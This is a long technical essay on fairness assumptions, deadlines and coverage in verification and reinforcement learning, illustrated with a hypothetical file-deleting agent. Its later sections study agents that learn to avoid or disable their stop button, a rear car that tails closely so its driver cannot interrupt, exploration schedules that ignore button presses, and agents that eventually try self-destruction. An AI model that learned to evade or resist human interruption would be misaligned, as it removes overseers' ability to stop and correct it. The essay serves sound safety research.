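No finite run can confirm that a bound exists, since the agent may stop deleting files tomorrow. But a method that may change its answer can track the longest time the agent has gone without taking any one action, including waits still in progress. It outputs "no" whenever this record rises and "yes" at every other step. If there is a bound, the record eventually stops rising, and the method outputs only "yes" from then on. If there is none, it outputs "no" infinitely often. The claim that some unknown bound exists is therefore verifiable in the limit, while the claim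 that the agent deletes files infinitely often is not.

Alur and Henzinger give two reasons to expect a bound in practice. One is that any real scheduler that doesn't use chance has finitely many memory states. If it has k states and runs one process more than k times in a row, it must repeat a state during that stretch. It could then loop through the same states forever and starve the other process, so it isn't fair. Every fair scheduler with k states is therefore k-bounded. The bound may not help a tester much, because the number of memory states is usually enormous.

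The other reason concerns processes on separate processors. Suppose one processor needs 1 to 3 milliseconds per instruction and the other needs 2 to 10. The first can complete at most 11 instructions between two consecutive instructions of the second, so the schedule is 11-bounded. A bound exists for any four fixed times that are positive and finite. If the processors' speeds can drift apart without limit, there may be no bound.

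They also define two versions that take availability into account. A run is *weakly k-bounded* if no action stays available for more than k consecutive steps without the agent taking it. It is *strongly k-bounded* if the agent never passes up an available action at k steps, however far apart those steps are. If the user withdraws permission every evening for the agent to delete files, an agent that never deletes anything can satisfy the weak version but breaks the strong one after enough days.

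### What the unknown bound buys

Some programs meet a requirement under finitary fairness but not under ordinary fairness. In an example adapted from Alur and Henzinger, x starts as true and y starts at 1. One process keeps switching x between true and false, and the other keeps adding 1 to y. The requirement is that at some point x is true while y is not a power of 2. Alur and Henzinger start y at 0, but this meets the requirement immediately because 0 is not a power of 2.

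A fair scheduler can prevent this from happening. It switches x to false, lets y rise to 2, switches x to true and back, lets y rise to 4, and so on. Both processes run infinitely often, but x is true only when y is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. To do this, the scheduler must let the second process run 2 times in a row, then 4, then 8, which eventually exceeds any bound k. If k is 100, for example, y can't rise from 128 to 256 without an interruption, so the first process must switch x at some value in between. Just before or just after that switch, x is true while y is not a power of 2. The requirement is therefore met by the time y reaches 256. The same reasoning works for every k.

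Finitary and ordinary fairness can differ here because the variable y has infinitely many possible values. Alur and Henzinger prove that the two guarantee exactly the same temporal-logic requirements for a program with finitely many states. If a fair run of such a program violates a requirement, then so does some fair run that ends in a repeating loop, and a repeating loop has a longest gap.

Finitary fairness also simplifies proofs. Consider a program that adds 1 to x for as long as the scheduler chooses, then starts subtracting 1, possibly with idle steps in between, and stops when x reaches 0. Under ordinary fairness it must stop, but it may take any number of steps, so the usual proof requires a measure that can start at infinity. Alur and Henzinger add a variable b for the unknown bound. The program can then add at most b times, and idle at most b times before each subtraction, so it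 stops within (b + 1)² steps. The proof can therefore use an ordinary whole number that falls at every step.

The best-known gain is in *distributed consensus*. Several processes each start with 0 or 1 and must agree on one of the starting values, even if some of them crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that, under ordinary fairness, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this if even one process may fail. A process that receives no messages from another can't determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

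Under finitary fairness the problem has a solution, which Alur and Henzinger adapt from earlier work by Alur, Attiya and Taubenfeld. The processes work in rounds:

1. In round r, a process announces the value it prefers. If the shared register for that round is empty, it also writes its value there.
2. If no process has announced the opposite value in that round, it decides on its own.
3. Otherwise it waits r steps, adopts the value in the register, and goes on to round r + 1.

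Two processes can still disagree after a round only if both found the register empty and one read it back before the other finished writing. Once r exceeds the unknown bound, every running process takes at least one step during the wait, so the slower one finishes writing before the other reads the register back. The processes don't need the bound as an input, because the waits keep growing until they are long enough.

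Storing the growing round numbers requires unlimited memory. Alur and Henzinger prove that no algorithm with finite memory solves the problem under finitary fairness.

### An agent that chooses at random breaks every deadline

Alur and Henzinger note in a footnote that their assumption doesn't cover schedulers that use chance. If a scheduler tosses a fair coin to choose between two processes, its schedule is fair with probability one and bounded with probability zero.

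The same is true of an agent that chooses uniformly among read, write, ask and delete. The chance that it deletes nothing in a given 50-step window is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. An endless run contains infinitely many such windows that don't overlap, each with the same chance of lacking a deletion, so with probability one some of them contain no deletion. The same argument works for windows of any length k. So with probability one, the colleague's original claim is true of this agent and "some deadline exists" is false.

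How soon the agent misses a deadline depends heavily on k. The table covers only deletions, and its times assume the agent takes a thousand steps a second.

| Deadline k | Chance that a given window has no deletion | Average number of steps until a window has none | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.24% | about 1,700 | 1.7 seconds |
| 50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 7 million | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1.2 × 10¹³ | 400 years |

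A designer who picks k = 100 will probably never see this agent miss the deadline, even though the agent is certain to miss it in an endless run.

A deadline that grows slowly avoids the problem. Alur and Henzinger consider schedules in which the permitted wait increases with time, such as the one above with ever longer stretches of l. For the random agent, let the deadline after step n be 8 ln n steps, which is about 110 steps when n is a million. The chance of missing a given action falls roughly as 1/n^2.3. The sum of these chances is finite, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent misses only finitely many deadlines, with probability one.

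The bound can also be applied only to choices that don't involve chance. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana do this for programs that toss coins while a scheduler makes the remaining choices. They call the scheduler k-bounded if it never skips an option more than k times in a row, however the coins land. An operating system could meet such a bound when scheduling the file-handling agent, even if the agent chooses its actions at random.

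### A deadline with a probability attached

The colleague can also allow for occasional misses by claiming only that, from any step and whatever has happened before, the agent has at least a 99% chance of taking all four actions within the next 21 steps. For the uniform agent, the chance of missing a particular action in 21 steps is (3/4)²¹, or about 0.24%, so the chance of missing at least one of the four is at most 0.96%. With 20 steps, that chance is about 1.3%, so 21 is the shortest deadline that meets the 99% requirement.

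This claim implies that the agent takes every action infinitely often with probability one. The 99% applies whatever has happened before, so the chance that the agent misses a given action in all of m successive windows is at most 0.01ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows.

The tester can't judge the claim from a single window, because an agent that meets a 99% requirement can still miss one window in a hundred. Instead, the tester starts the agent many times and counts the misses. If the claim is true, 1,000 independent runs of 21 steps should contain at most about 10 misses on average, and the chance of 16 or more is below 5%. An agent that never deletes anything misses in every run, and if the claim were true, the chance of misses in both of the first two runs would be at most 1 in 10,000.

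The tester can also collect evidence *for* the claim. After 299 runs without a miss, the tester can reject a miss rate of 1% or more with a 5% risk of error, as with the 299 steps in the previous section. Both calculations need only the results of the runs, because each run has a definite result after 21 steps.

Many windows from one long run can't always replace fresh runs. They would work for the uniform agent, whose choices are independent. But if an agent decides by a single coin toss at the start whether it will ever delete files, one run shows only one outcome of the toss, however long the run is. Fresh runs, however, test only the agent's first 21 steps. To test the claim about step 100,000, the tester has to let many runs get that far, because an agent whose exploration fades could pass at the start and fail there.

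The two kinds of deadline also need different monitoring languages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, gives "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as a requirement for language-model pipelines that a monitor can check in past-time temporal logic. That logic can't express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because it has no way to count. For the same reason, a monitor for "at most 1% of windows miss an action" would need a language with arithmetic.

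Learning theorists use a similar deadline to turn convergence "in the limit" into a number of steps. For Q-learning, they often state the result in terms of the cover time described earlier. Li and colleagues' comparison includes a bound from *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) that grows with the cover time raised to the power 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.9, doubling the cover time multiplies that bound by 1,024. Even-Dar and Mansour show with an example that the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) can't be avoided if the learning rate falls as 1/t. Li and colleagues use a constant learning rate, and doubling the cover time only doubles their bound.

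### Choosing the deadline

The user's needs are often the best basis for choosing k. If the disk has room for 2,000 more files and the agent may write one at each step, a deletion at step 5,000 is too late, even if the agent typically waits that long.

A designer who knows the agent's probabilities can calculate k. If each of m actions has a probability of at least p at every step, the chance of missing at least one of them in k steps is at most m(1 − p)ᵏ. For four actions with p = 1/4, a risk of one in a million per window requires k = 53, only 32 more steps than a risk of 1% requires.

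Taking k from a log is riskier, because the longest wait so far plus a generous margin can still be too short a deadline. The agent from earlier explores with probability 0.5/n at visit n. Even if the tester allows ten times as many further visits as the whole log contains, there is about a 74% chance that the agent deletes nothing in that time.

If k is too small, the tester rejects agents that do what the user needs, and if it is too large, the tester accepts agents that keep the user waiting and has to run each test longer before an agent can fail it. The person who chooses k may not be affected by either problem.

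In distributed systems, designers can sometimes choose which kind of failure a wrong bound will cause. A process might treat 100 steps of silence as proof that its partner has crashed, and decide alone. If the partner was only slow, the two may decide on different values. In the consensus algorithm above, a wait that is too short only adds another round, because agreement holds on every schedule, bounded or not.

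Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, make this a condition of the problem. In one of their models, bounds on message delays and relative processor speeds exist but aren't known in advance, and a protocol must work whatever they are. In another, the bounds are known but hold only from some unknown time onward. *Making Byzantine Consensus Live* (2020) describes the usual aim of such protocols as safety under all circumstances and progress only when the network is synchronous. If assumptions about the network are wrong, users then have to wait but don't get conflicting answers.

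The error is harder to contain when a proof of progress uses the bound as a premise. A deadline assumes more than fairness does, and van Glabbeek (2019) warns in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* that fairness assumptions already lead to false conclusions in many situations.

### One bound for all runs

So far each run could have its own bound. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, ask for one bound that covers every run of a system. They observe that designers who write "eventually" usually mean "within k steps" for some k they can't name, perhaps because the system doesn't exist yet or may change. They therefore add the operator *prompt-eventually* to temporal logic. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if, for some single k, all its runs satisfy the formula when "prompt-eventually" is read as "within k steps".

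For an event that has to happen only once, promptness adds nothing to "eventually" on a single run. If the agent deletes a file at step 12,000, it has done so within 12,000 steps. Promptness is a stronger requirement when the same k must cover every run. The earlier agent doesn't meet it, because it always reads for a finite number of steps before it deletes a file, but that number has no upper limit.

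That agent needs infinitely many states. In a system with n states, if every run contains a deletion, then every run contains one within about n steps, since a longer wait would contain a loop that the system could repeat forever without deleting anything. But Kupferman and colleagues show that other "eventually" requirements can have no bound that holds for every run, even in a system with three states. Suppose the file-handling agent starts by reading and may do so forever. At any step it may instead delete one file, after which it only reads. Every run reaches a point after which the agent never deletes anything. But for any k, the agent can read for k steps before deleting its file, so no k bounds the wait for that point.

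One method for checking promptness colors the steps of a run alternately green and red, in blocks of any length. If every block has at most k steps and every awaited event happens within two blocks, then no wait exceeds 2k. To show that a system is not prompt, the method searches for a colored run in which some event fails to happen within two blocks and every block contains a repeated state. The system can repeat the loop inside each block any number of times, so the wait can exceed any k.

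In the worst case, this takes no more memory than checking ordinary temporal logic, but the deadline may be very long. Kupferman and colleagues construct a formula of length proportional to n that makes the system count up to 2ⁿ − 1, so for n = 40 the shortest possible deadline is around 10¹² steps.

Promptness can't be checked one run at a time, so it is not a property in the sense used here. *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024) expresses it in a logic that compares runs, by stating that some request, among all the requests in all the runs, waits at least as long for its response as any other.

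### Turning "eventually" into a safety check

For a system with finitely many states, tools that handle only safety properties can be used to check an "eventually" requirement. The simplest translation replaces "eventually deletes" with "deletes within n steps", where n is the number of states. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) describes how to do this with a step counter, but reports that it is extremely inefficient because the check always has to go through all n steps.

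Their own translation looks for a loop. They extend the system so that it can save a copy of its current state once, at any step, and they add a flag that turns on once a deletion has happened. They then require the flag to be on whenever the system returns to the saved state. This is a safety property, and it holds exactly when every run of the original system contains a deletion. A run with no deletion must visit some state twice, and saving that state on the first visit exposes the violation. Conversely, any violation reveals a loop that the system can repeat forever without deleting anything.

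In their example, a counter is required to eventually reach the state −1, but it only cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The step counter finds the violation after five steps, and the loop search finds it after four, when the cycle returns to 0. The difference is larger in systems with many states and short loops. However, if the original system has n states, the extended system can have up to 2n(n + 1), or about two million for a system with a thousand.

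The translation can also account for fairness. Biere and colleagues give an example in which two tasks each count to 7, but only one can move at a time. If the first task gets every turn, the second never reaches 7. They therefore accept a loop as a counterexample only if both tasks get a turn within it.

Fairness matters for the uniform agent too. If reading a file leaves everything unchanged, the agent can read twice and return to the same state without deleting anything. Such a loop refutes the claim that *every* run contains a deletion, although a deletion still has probability one. A check that accepts only loops in which the agent takes each available action excludes this counterexample.

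*Avoiding the Shoals*, by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, presents another such reduction, an algorithm that replaces one liveness check with a sequence of safety checks. All these methods need a description of the system's states and possible steps, which the tester's log doesn't provide. The loop search also requires finitely many states, because an agent with a file that keeps growing can run forever without making a deletion or completing a loop.

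## Which safety claims follow from eventual coverage and which need a deadline

Suppose the file-handling agent gets through a long test without doing any harm, and its developer wants to give it to customers. The argument for doing so rests on three premises:

1. By the end of the test, the agent has tried every action in every state.
2. If an action is harmful in some state, the harm shows when the agent tries it there.
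3. After release, the agent will meet only states that it met in the test.

The argument is valid. Every action the agent takes after release will be one it has already tried in the same state without harm, so the agent is safe to release in the everyday sense of "safe".

### The first premise needs a date

*Eventual coverage* is the assumption that the agent will eventually take every action in every state. We also assume that there are finitely many states. Eventual coverage doesn't guarantee that the first premise holds at any given release date. If the test ends at step 10,000, an agent that first deletes a file at step 10,001 can satisfy eventual coverage and still violate the premise. The same is true for any other end date if the agent first deletes a file one step later.

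Eventual coverage implies no safety property except the trivial one that every run satisfies. For any other safety property S, some run violates S, and a finite beginning of that run already rules S out. Because eventual coverage is a liveness property, this beginning has a continuation in which the agent takes every action in every state. The resulting run satisfies eventual coverage but violates S, so eventual coverage does not imply S. Coverage with a deadline, such as "the agent has tried everything by step 10,000", is itself a safety property, because the first 10,000 steps refute it whenever it is false.

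If a description of what the agent can do is machine closed with the assumption of eventual coverage, any safety property that follows from both already follows from the description alone. Stronger assumptions, such as that the agent takes every action infinitely often or within some unknown number of steps, are also liveness properties, and the same proof applies to them.

If the agent has a deadline of k steps to try every action in every state, and meets it, a developer who tests it for k steps can rely on the test having included every action in every state.

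But if the log records every state and action, the tester can tick off the combinations without assuming coverage. The deadline helps the tester decide in advance how long to test. It also helps when the tester can't check every log, for example because the developer trains a thousand copies of the agent and the tester inspects only a sample.

### The other two premises

The deadline doesn't establish the second premise, that trying a harmful action reveals the harm. Deleting a user's only backup does no visible harm until the disk fails, perhaps a year later. Harm can also depend on chance. If deleting a file in a certain state corrupts another file once in a thousand times, a single try will probably show nothing, and the tester needs 2,995 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the harm. A deadline for the first try guarantees only one of these, but a deadline that applies to every window of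 k steps guarantees all of them within 2,995k steps.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a state has to include everything that affects what the agent does next, including its memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that flies to a destination while avoiding other aircraft. Its policy sees only part of the traffic, so it keeps a memory of earlier observations. When a pilot or an onboard safety system temporarily takes over the steering, the memory keeps updating, but on observations that result from maneuvers the policy didn't choose.

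In the study, the risk of collision was higher after such an interruption, once the policy was steering again. The study also tested three designs that feed information about the interruption into the memory, and the best cut these collisions by 74%. A test without interruptions could cover every position of the drone and the traffic and still miss the memory states that follow an interruption.

### Learning from the stop button

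Interruptions can also affect what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them in a warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended the shutdowns to discourage it from going out. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

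They therefore want an agent that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their model, obeying the button means following a fixed *interruption policy*, such as standing still. If someone presses the button at step t, the agent obeys with probability θₜ and otherwise follows its own policy.

An agent's own policy is *safely interruptible*, in the stronger of their two senses, if for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy there is a sequence θₜ that approaches 1 such that, with probability one,

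V\*ₜ − Vₜ → 0.

V\*ₜ is the expected future reward from the agent's situation at step t if the best possible policy takes over, and Vₜ is the expected future reward if the agent continues with its own policy. Both assume no more interruptions. Interruptions may bias the agent for a while, but the bias has to vanish in the limit.

If the agent obeyed every interruption and people always interrupted it in a certain state, it would never learn what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that avoid this. In the first, at the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and ignores the interruption button with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If the agent has m actions, it takes each one with probability at least cc′/(mn). These probabilities add up to infinity over repeated visits, so the agent takes every action infinitely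 often.

The second schedule uses c/log t and c′/log t at step t, whatever the state. The proof uses a lower bound on the chance that the agent reaches a given state and takes a given action there. If the agent can get between any two states in 10 steps on average, has four actions, and c = c′ = 1, that bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ after a million steps. The true chance may be much higher, but the proof requires only that the bounds add up to infinity, which they do.

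Q-learning is safely interruptible with either schedule if the agent can reach every state from every other and the usual conditions on rewards and learning rates hold. When Q-learning updates an estimate, it uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Interruptions therefore change how often the agent updates each estimate, but not the value the estimate approaches.

SARSA updates its value estimates using the action the agent takes next, which may be the one that the button forces. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or use a second state and earn 1 per step. An interruption in the second state forces an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second plan is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if people always press the button there and the agent obeys at least half the time. Staying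 in the first state is worth 1.8, so SARSA learns to stay there, where nobody will interrupt it. Updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy fixes this.

According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems, off-policy methods such as Q-learning are safely interruptible because they don't depend on which policy the agent follows while learning, whereas on-policy methods such as SARSA are not, though a simple change sometimes fixes them. But Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this division doesn't predict which learners adapt to interruptions, since one generalization of SARSA matches Q-learning in the limit.

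### What an audit can find out

Suppose the file-handling agent learns by Q-learning, and at every visit to a certain state its user presses the button, and the press makes the agent read a file. Let c and c′ both be 0.5. As long as the agent rates some other action above deleting, it deletes a file at the nth visit with probability 1/(16n). With probability one, it will delete files infinitely often, as the theorem requires. But it has a 54% chance of deleting nothing in the first 10,000 visits, and a 41% chance of deleting nothing in the first million. For a 95% chance of seeing a deletion, an auditor needs about 3.5 × 10²⁰ visits, which would take 11 billion years at a thousand visits a second.

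In 41% of audits of a million visits, the agent's estimate for deleting a file in that state is still the initial value its designer set.

An auditor who finds that the agent avoids the button hasn't refuted the theorem or its premise of infinite exploration, because the agent may still explore enough to lose the bias. Even if a test finds no bias, the theorem doesn't rule out bias later, because it gives no date after which the bias will stay small. Reading the code lets the auditor check the exploration schedule, but not derive such a date from the theorem.

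Orseau and Armstrong did care about speed. They adapted an earlier design into an agent that is safely interruptible in every computable deterministic environment, in a weaker sense that requires only that the average loss approach zero. The original design explores so rarely that the agent would have to ignore the button with a probability that falls as 1/log(log t), where t is the number of steps. After a million steps, it would still ignore 38% of presses. They called this rate unsatisfyingly slow and increased exploration so that the agent could use 1/log t instead, which lowers the figure at a million steps to about 7%. Both schedules lead to full obedience in the limit.

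AI Safety Gridworlds needed a score computable from a finite test. In a footnote, the paper describes its score as an imperfect approximation of Orseau and Armstrong's definition, and warns that the score can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

### Several agents at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends safe interruptibility to groups of agents. In its example, one self-driving car follows another. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when the car behind is so close that he fears a collision. His braking slows both cars, so the rear car learns to follow too closely, which keeps Adam from interrupting.

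When several agents learn at once, they may not settle on any optimal policy, so a definition based on optimality in the limit doesn't fit. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions:

1. There is a sequence θₜ approaching 1 that still lets the agents take every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next estimates don't depend on θₜ.

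The first condition is still untestable. The second applies to each update separately, so an auditor can check it by reading the learning rule. Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, and interruptions can still steer a group of agents toward one equilibrium over another by making some updates more frequent.

Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent sees what the others do, but fails the second if each sees only its own action. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Agent B currently favors 1, and its button also forces it to choose 1. When agent A chooses 0, it earns a reward only if B ignores the button, explores and happens to draw 0. This has probability (1 − θₜ)ε/2, where 1 − θₜ is the probability that B ignores the button and ε is the probability that it explores. The rewards A learns to expect therefore depend on B's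 button, even though A doesn't know the button exists. This can be fixed by telling all the agents whenever any of them has been interrupted, and discarding those steps.

One of the paper's two exploration schedules seems to fade too fast. For m agents, it makes both the probability of exploring and the probability of ignoring the button proportional to 1 over the mth root of n. In the worst case, users press every button at every step. The agents can then take a combination of actions that no agent favors and no button forces only if all m of them ignore their buttons and explore at the same time. The probability of this is proportional to 1/n × 1/n, or 1/n², and the sum over all n is finite. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agents therefore take that combination only finitely often, which no finite log could prove. Using the 2mth root would fix this, and the paper's other schedule,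 based on 1/log t, avoids the problem.

The paper designs its schedules for this worst case and says that faster ones may work in practice. That is probably true, but anyone who picks a faster one has to know how often people will interrupt the agents.

"Interruptibility" now also has a more immediate meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends building the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. "The agent stops within one step of every press" is a safety property, so a single ignored press refutes it. The schedules above fail this requirement because they make the agent ignore the button infinitely often. However, an agent that always stops might still learn to avoid situations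 where people press the button.

### Bounds that come with numbers

The finite-time results for Q-learning depend on numbers that describe how well a run covers the combinations of state and action.

The *minimum state-action occupancy*, μ_min, is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest combination of state and action. If there is only one state, and the agent chooses uniformly among four actions with probability 0.1 and otherwise reads, μ_min is 0.025. The *mixing time*, t_mix, is roughly the number of steps until the agent's starting point has little influence on where it is.

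Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the current bound for an agent that learns while following a fixed policy. With high probability, every estimate is within ξ of its true value after a number of steps on the order of

1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ξ²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound requires suitable learning rates and a run whose long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it starts.

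In T steps the agent updates its rarest estimate about μ_min × T times, so halving μ_min doubles the run length it needs. For μ_min = 0.025, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the first term is 40 million. The 2020 bound of Li and colleagues had 1 − γ to the fifth power, which makes that term ten times larger. Researchers have since proved a matching lower bound for the first term, so a better analysis of the same algorithm can't improve it much.

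The theorem also contains a constant factor whose value the monograph doesn't give. A developer can use the bound to see how the required time grows, but has to work out the constant to get a number of steps before these figures can inform a release date.

Li and colleagues base one bound on the cover time, which they define as the smallest number of steps within which the agent, wherever it starts, has at least a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. The cover time is therefore a deadline with a known minimum chance of being met. After seven such periods, the chance that the agent still hasn't tried some combination of state and action is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. Their proof divides the run into stretches long enough to cover every combination, and each stretch improves the estimates about as much as updating all of them together would. Chen and colleagues note that this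 argument also works for runs that never mix, as long as the cover time is finite.

A learning agent usually changes its policy as it goes, which these bounds don't allow. Nanda and Chen's bound does allow it, if the agent always explores with at least some fixed probability ε. But their bound grows quickly as ε shrinks, because its leading term is proportional to (1/ε)^(4r + 2), where r is roughly the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. Halving ε multiplies this term by 64 if r is 1, and by about four million if r is 5. This is only an upper bound, so the agent may learn much faster.

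### When the agent never tries an action

If the agent never deletes a file, μ_min is zero and the cover time is infinite, so no number of steps is enough for either bound. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the general bound "vacuous" in this case and notes that the case is common, because whoever collects the data may rule out actions that clearly perform badly.

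A better proof couldn't close this gap, because an agent that never deletes anything produces the same logs, with the same probabilities, whether deletion earns a high or low reward.

Yan and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of Q-learning that needs the log to cover only what the best policy would do. It lowers its estimates for combinations that are rare in the log, which steers the agent away from them. The number of steps it needs is proportional to a coefficient C\*, which limits the ratio of how often the best policy uses any combination to how often that combination appears in the log.

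If the best policy never deletes a file, the agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a log without deletions. But the log can't show that the best policy never deletes files. If the best policy does delete files, no finite C\* exists and the guarantee fails. Even when the guarantee applies, it covers only how much reward the learned policy earns. A developer can't use it to conclude that deletion is harmless, although it may justify releasing an agent that can't delete anything.

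### What the tester exchanges

The table compares the coverage assumptions for a known system with finitely many states. In this system, full coverage always remains possible, and the log records every state and action. A "pair" is an action in a state.

| Assumption | What follows | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually tries every pair | no dated claim | no |
| It tries every pair infinitely often | Q-learning's estimates converge in the limit, under the usual conditions | no |
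| It tries every pair within some unknown number of steps | no dated claim | no |
| It tries every pair within k steps | it has tried every pair by step k | yes |
| Its cover time is at most k | it has tried every pair by step 7k, with probability above 99% | only with some risk of error |

Moving from the first row to the fourth excludes some agents. Every agent that meets the deadline on all its runs satisfies eventual coverage, but many agents that satisfy eventual coverage miss the deadline. For example, the earlier agent that explores with probability 0.5/n at visit n often deletes nothing in its first 10,000 steps.

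In return for assuming a deadline, the tester gets a conclusion that holds by a specific time and an assumption that a finite test can refute. Suppose the tester assumes a deadline of 10,000 steps and the log of that length contains no deletion. The log refutes the assumption, so the tester knows that the first premise of the release argument is false. If the tester had assumed only eventual coverage, the premise would be just as false, but the log would be consistent with everything the tester had assumed.

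## When taking every action is itself the danger

The release argument depended on the agent having already tried every action. But if one action should never happen, an agent that has tried them all has already done the harm. When deletion is one of the actions, no run satisfies both "the agent eventually takes every action" and "the agent never deletes anything". A developer therefore can't keep a promise to customers that the agent never deletes files while relying on a learning theorem that requires it to keep trying every action. A tester can't detect this conflict from a log of 10,000 steps without a deletion, because the log is compatible with either claim.

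### Optimal from wherever the agent is

A *trap* is a set of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simple case with two actions. One leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell") and the other to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"). As with the two commands in Yang and colleagues' proof, the agent can't find out which is which until it has chosen, and if it chooses wrongly, it misses all m rewards over m steps. So no agent can guarantee that it will do nearly as well in every environment as it could have done from the start.

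*Asymptotic optimality* asks for less. It concerns the same gap as safe interruptibility, V\* − V, between how well the best possible policy would do from the agent's current situation and how well the agent's own policy does. Here each *value* is a weighted average of the rewards still to come, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions:

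- An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap approaches zero in every environment of a given class.
- It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time approaches zero, so it may make bad mistakes forever, but in an ever smaller share of its steps.

Both values start from wherever the agent has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has walked into hell therefore counts as optimal, since no policy does better there.

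They also proved that no agent without randomness can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments, for any computable way of discounting later rewards. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* presents Inq, an agent that achieves this kind of optimality by exploring at random. Inq reaches the optimal value with probability one in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

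### Trying everything, infinitely often

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. If a program can recognize a situation that keeps recurring, and a program can follow a deterministic rule for choosing actions, then for any number m, the agent will, with probability one, infinitely often follow that rule for m steps in a row from that situation.

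Suppose the situation is "the disk is more than half full", the rule is "delete the largest file", and m is 1. The agent deletes the largest file in this situation 40 times and then never again, although the disk keeps filling up. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 41st such deletion, then give a reward of 1 at every step forever. If a program can compute the real environment, it needs only an added counter to compute the second.

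The agent can't distinguish the two environments before the 41st deletion, so if it has some chance of stopping at 40 in the real one, it has the same chance in the other. In that second environment, an agent that stops at 40 passes up a value of 1 every time the disk is more than half full. The proof assumes that the real environment offers nothing close to a value of 1, so the gap never shrinks to zero. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 40. The proof extends to longer sequences by induction, because an agent that makes the first m − 1 moves infinitely often is infinitely often one move away from a possible heaven.

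The argument from continuation also applies here, with the agent in the tester's position. The agent can't refute the claim that some later deletion will bring maximal reward forever, because the next deletion might do so. A 41st attempt would show only whether the 41st deletion does.

Cohen and colleagues use the lemma to derive a theorem about events. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable situation keeps recurring, and following a certain computable rule for k steps from there would cause the event with probability greater than some fixed ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that rule from that situation infinitely often. After n separate attempts, the chance that the event hasn't happened is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. So with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

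The event in the paper's title is the agent's own destruction. An agent with this guarantee will either destroy itself or become what the paper calls *incapacitated*, meaning that it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. The word suits an advanced agent acting in the real world, though the paper acknowledges in a footnote that nobody would use it to describe a chess program. It also doesn't suit some other events. If the user permanently revokes the file-handling agent's permission to delete, the agent can no longer lose files this way, but it can still read and write as before. By the lemma, it will also keep *attempting* deletions, which now have no effect.

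A weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers only situations that make up a lasting share of all steps, so it is not enough for a situation to recur.

Neither version specifies a time. For example, suppose that each deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing a file that the agent needs in order to run. An agent that deletes with probability 0.025 at every step has a 50% chance of destroying itself by about step 27,700. The earlier agent, whose exploration fades as 0.5/n, is also certain to destroy itself eventually, but it reaches a 50% chance only after a number of visits that is about 2,400 digits long.

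### Which agents the theorem covers

The assumption about values near 1, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is fairly mild. It excludes only environments in which some course of action brings near-maximal rewards permanently, since an agent that recognized this could stop exploring. It still allows maximal rewards at infinitely many separate steps. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq, try everything even where the assumption fails.

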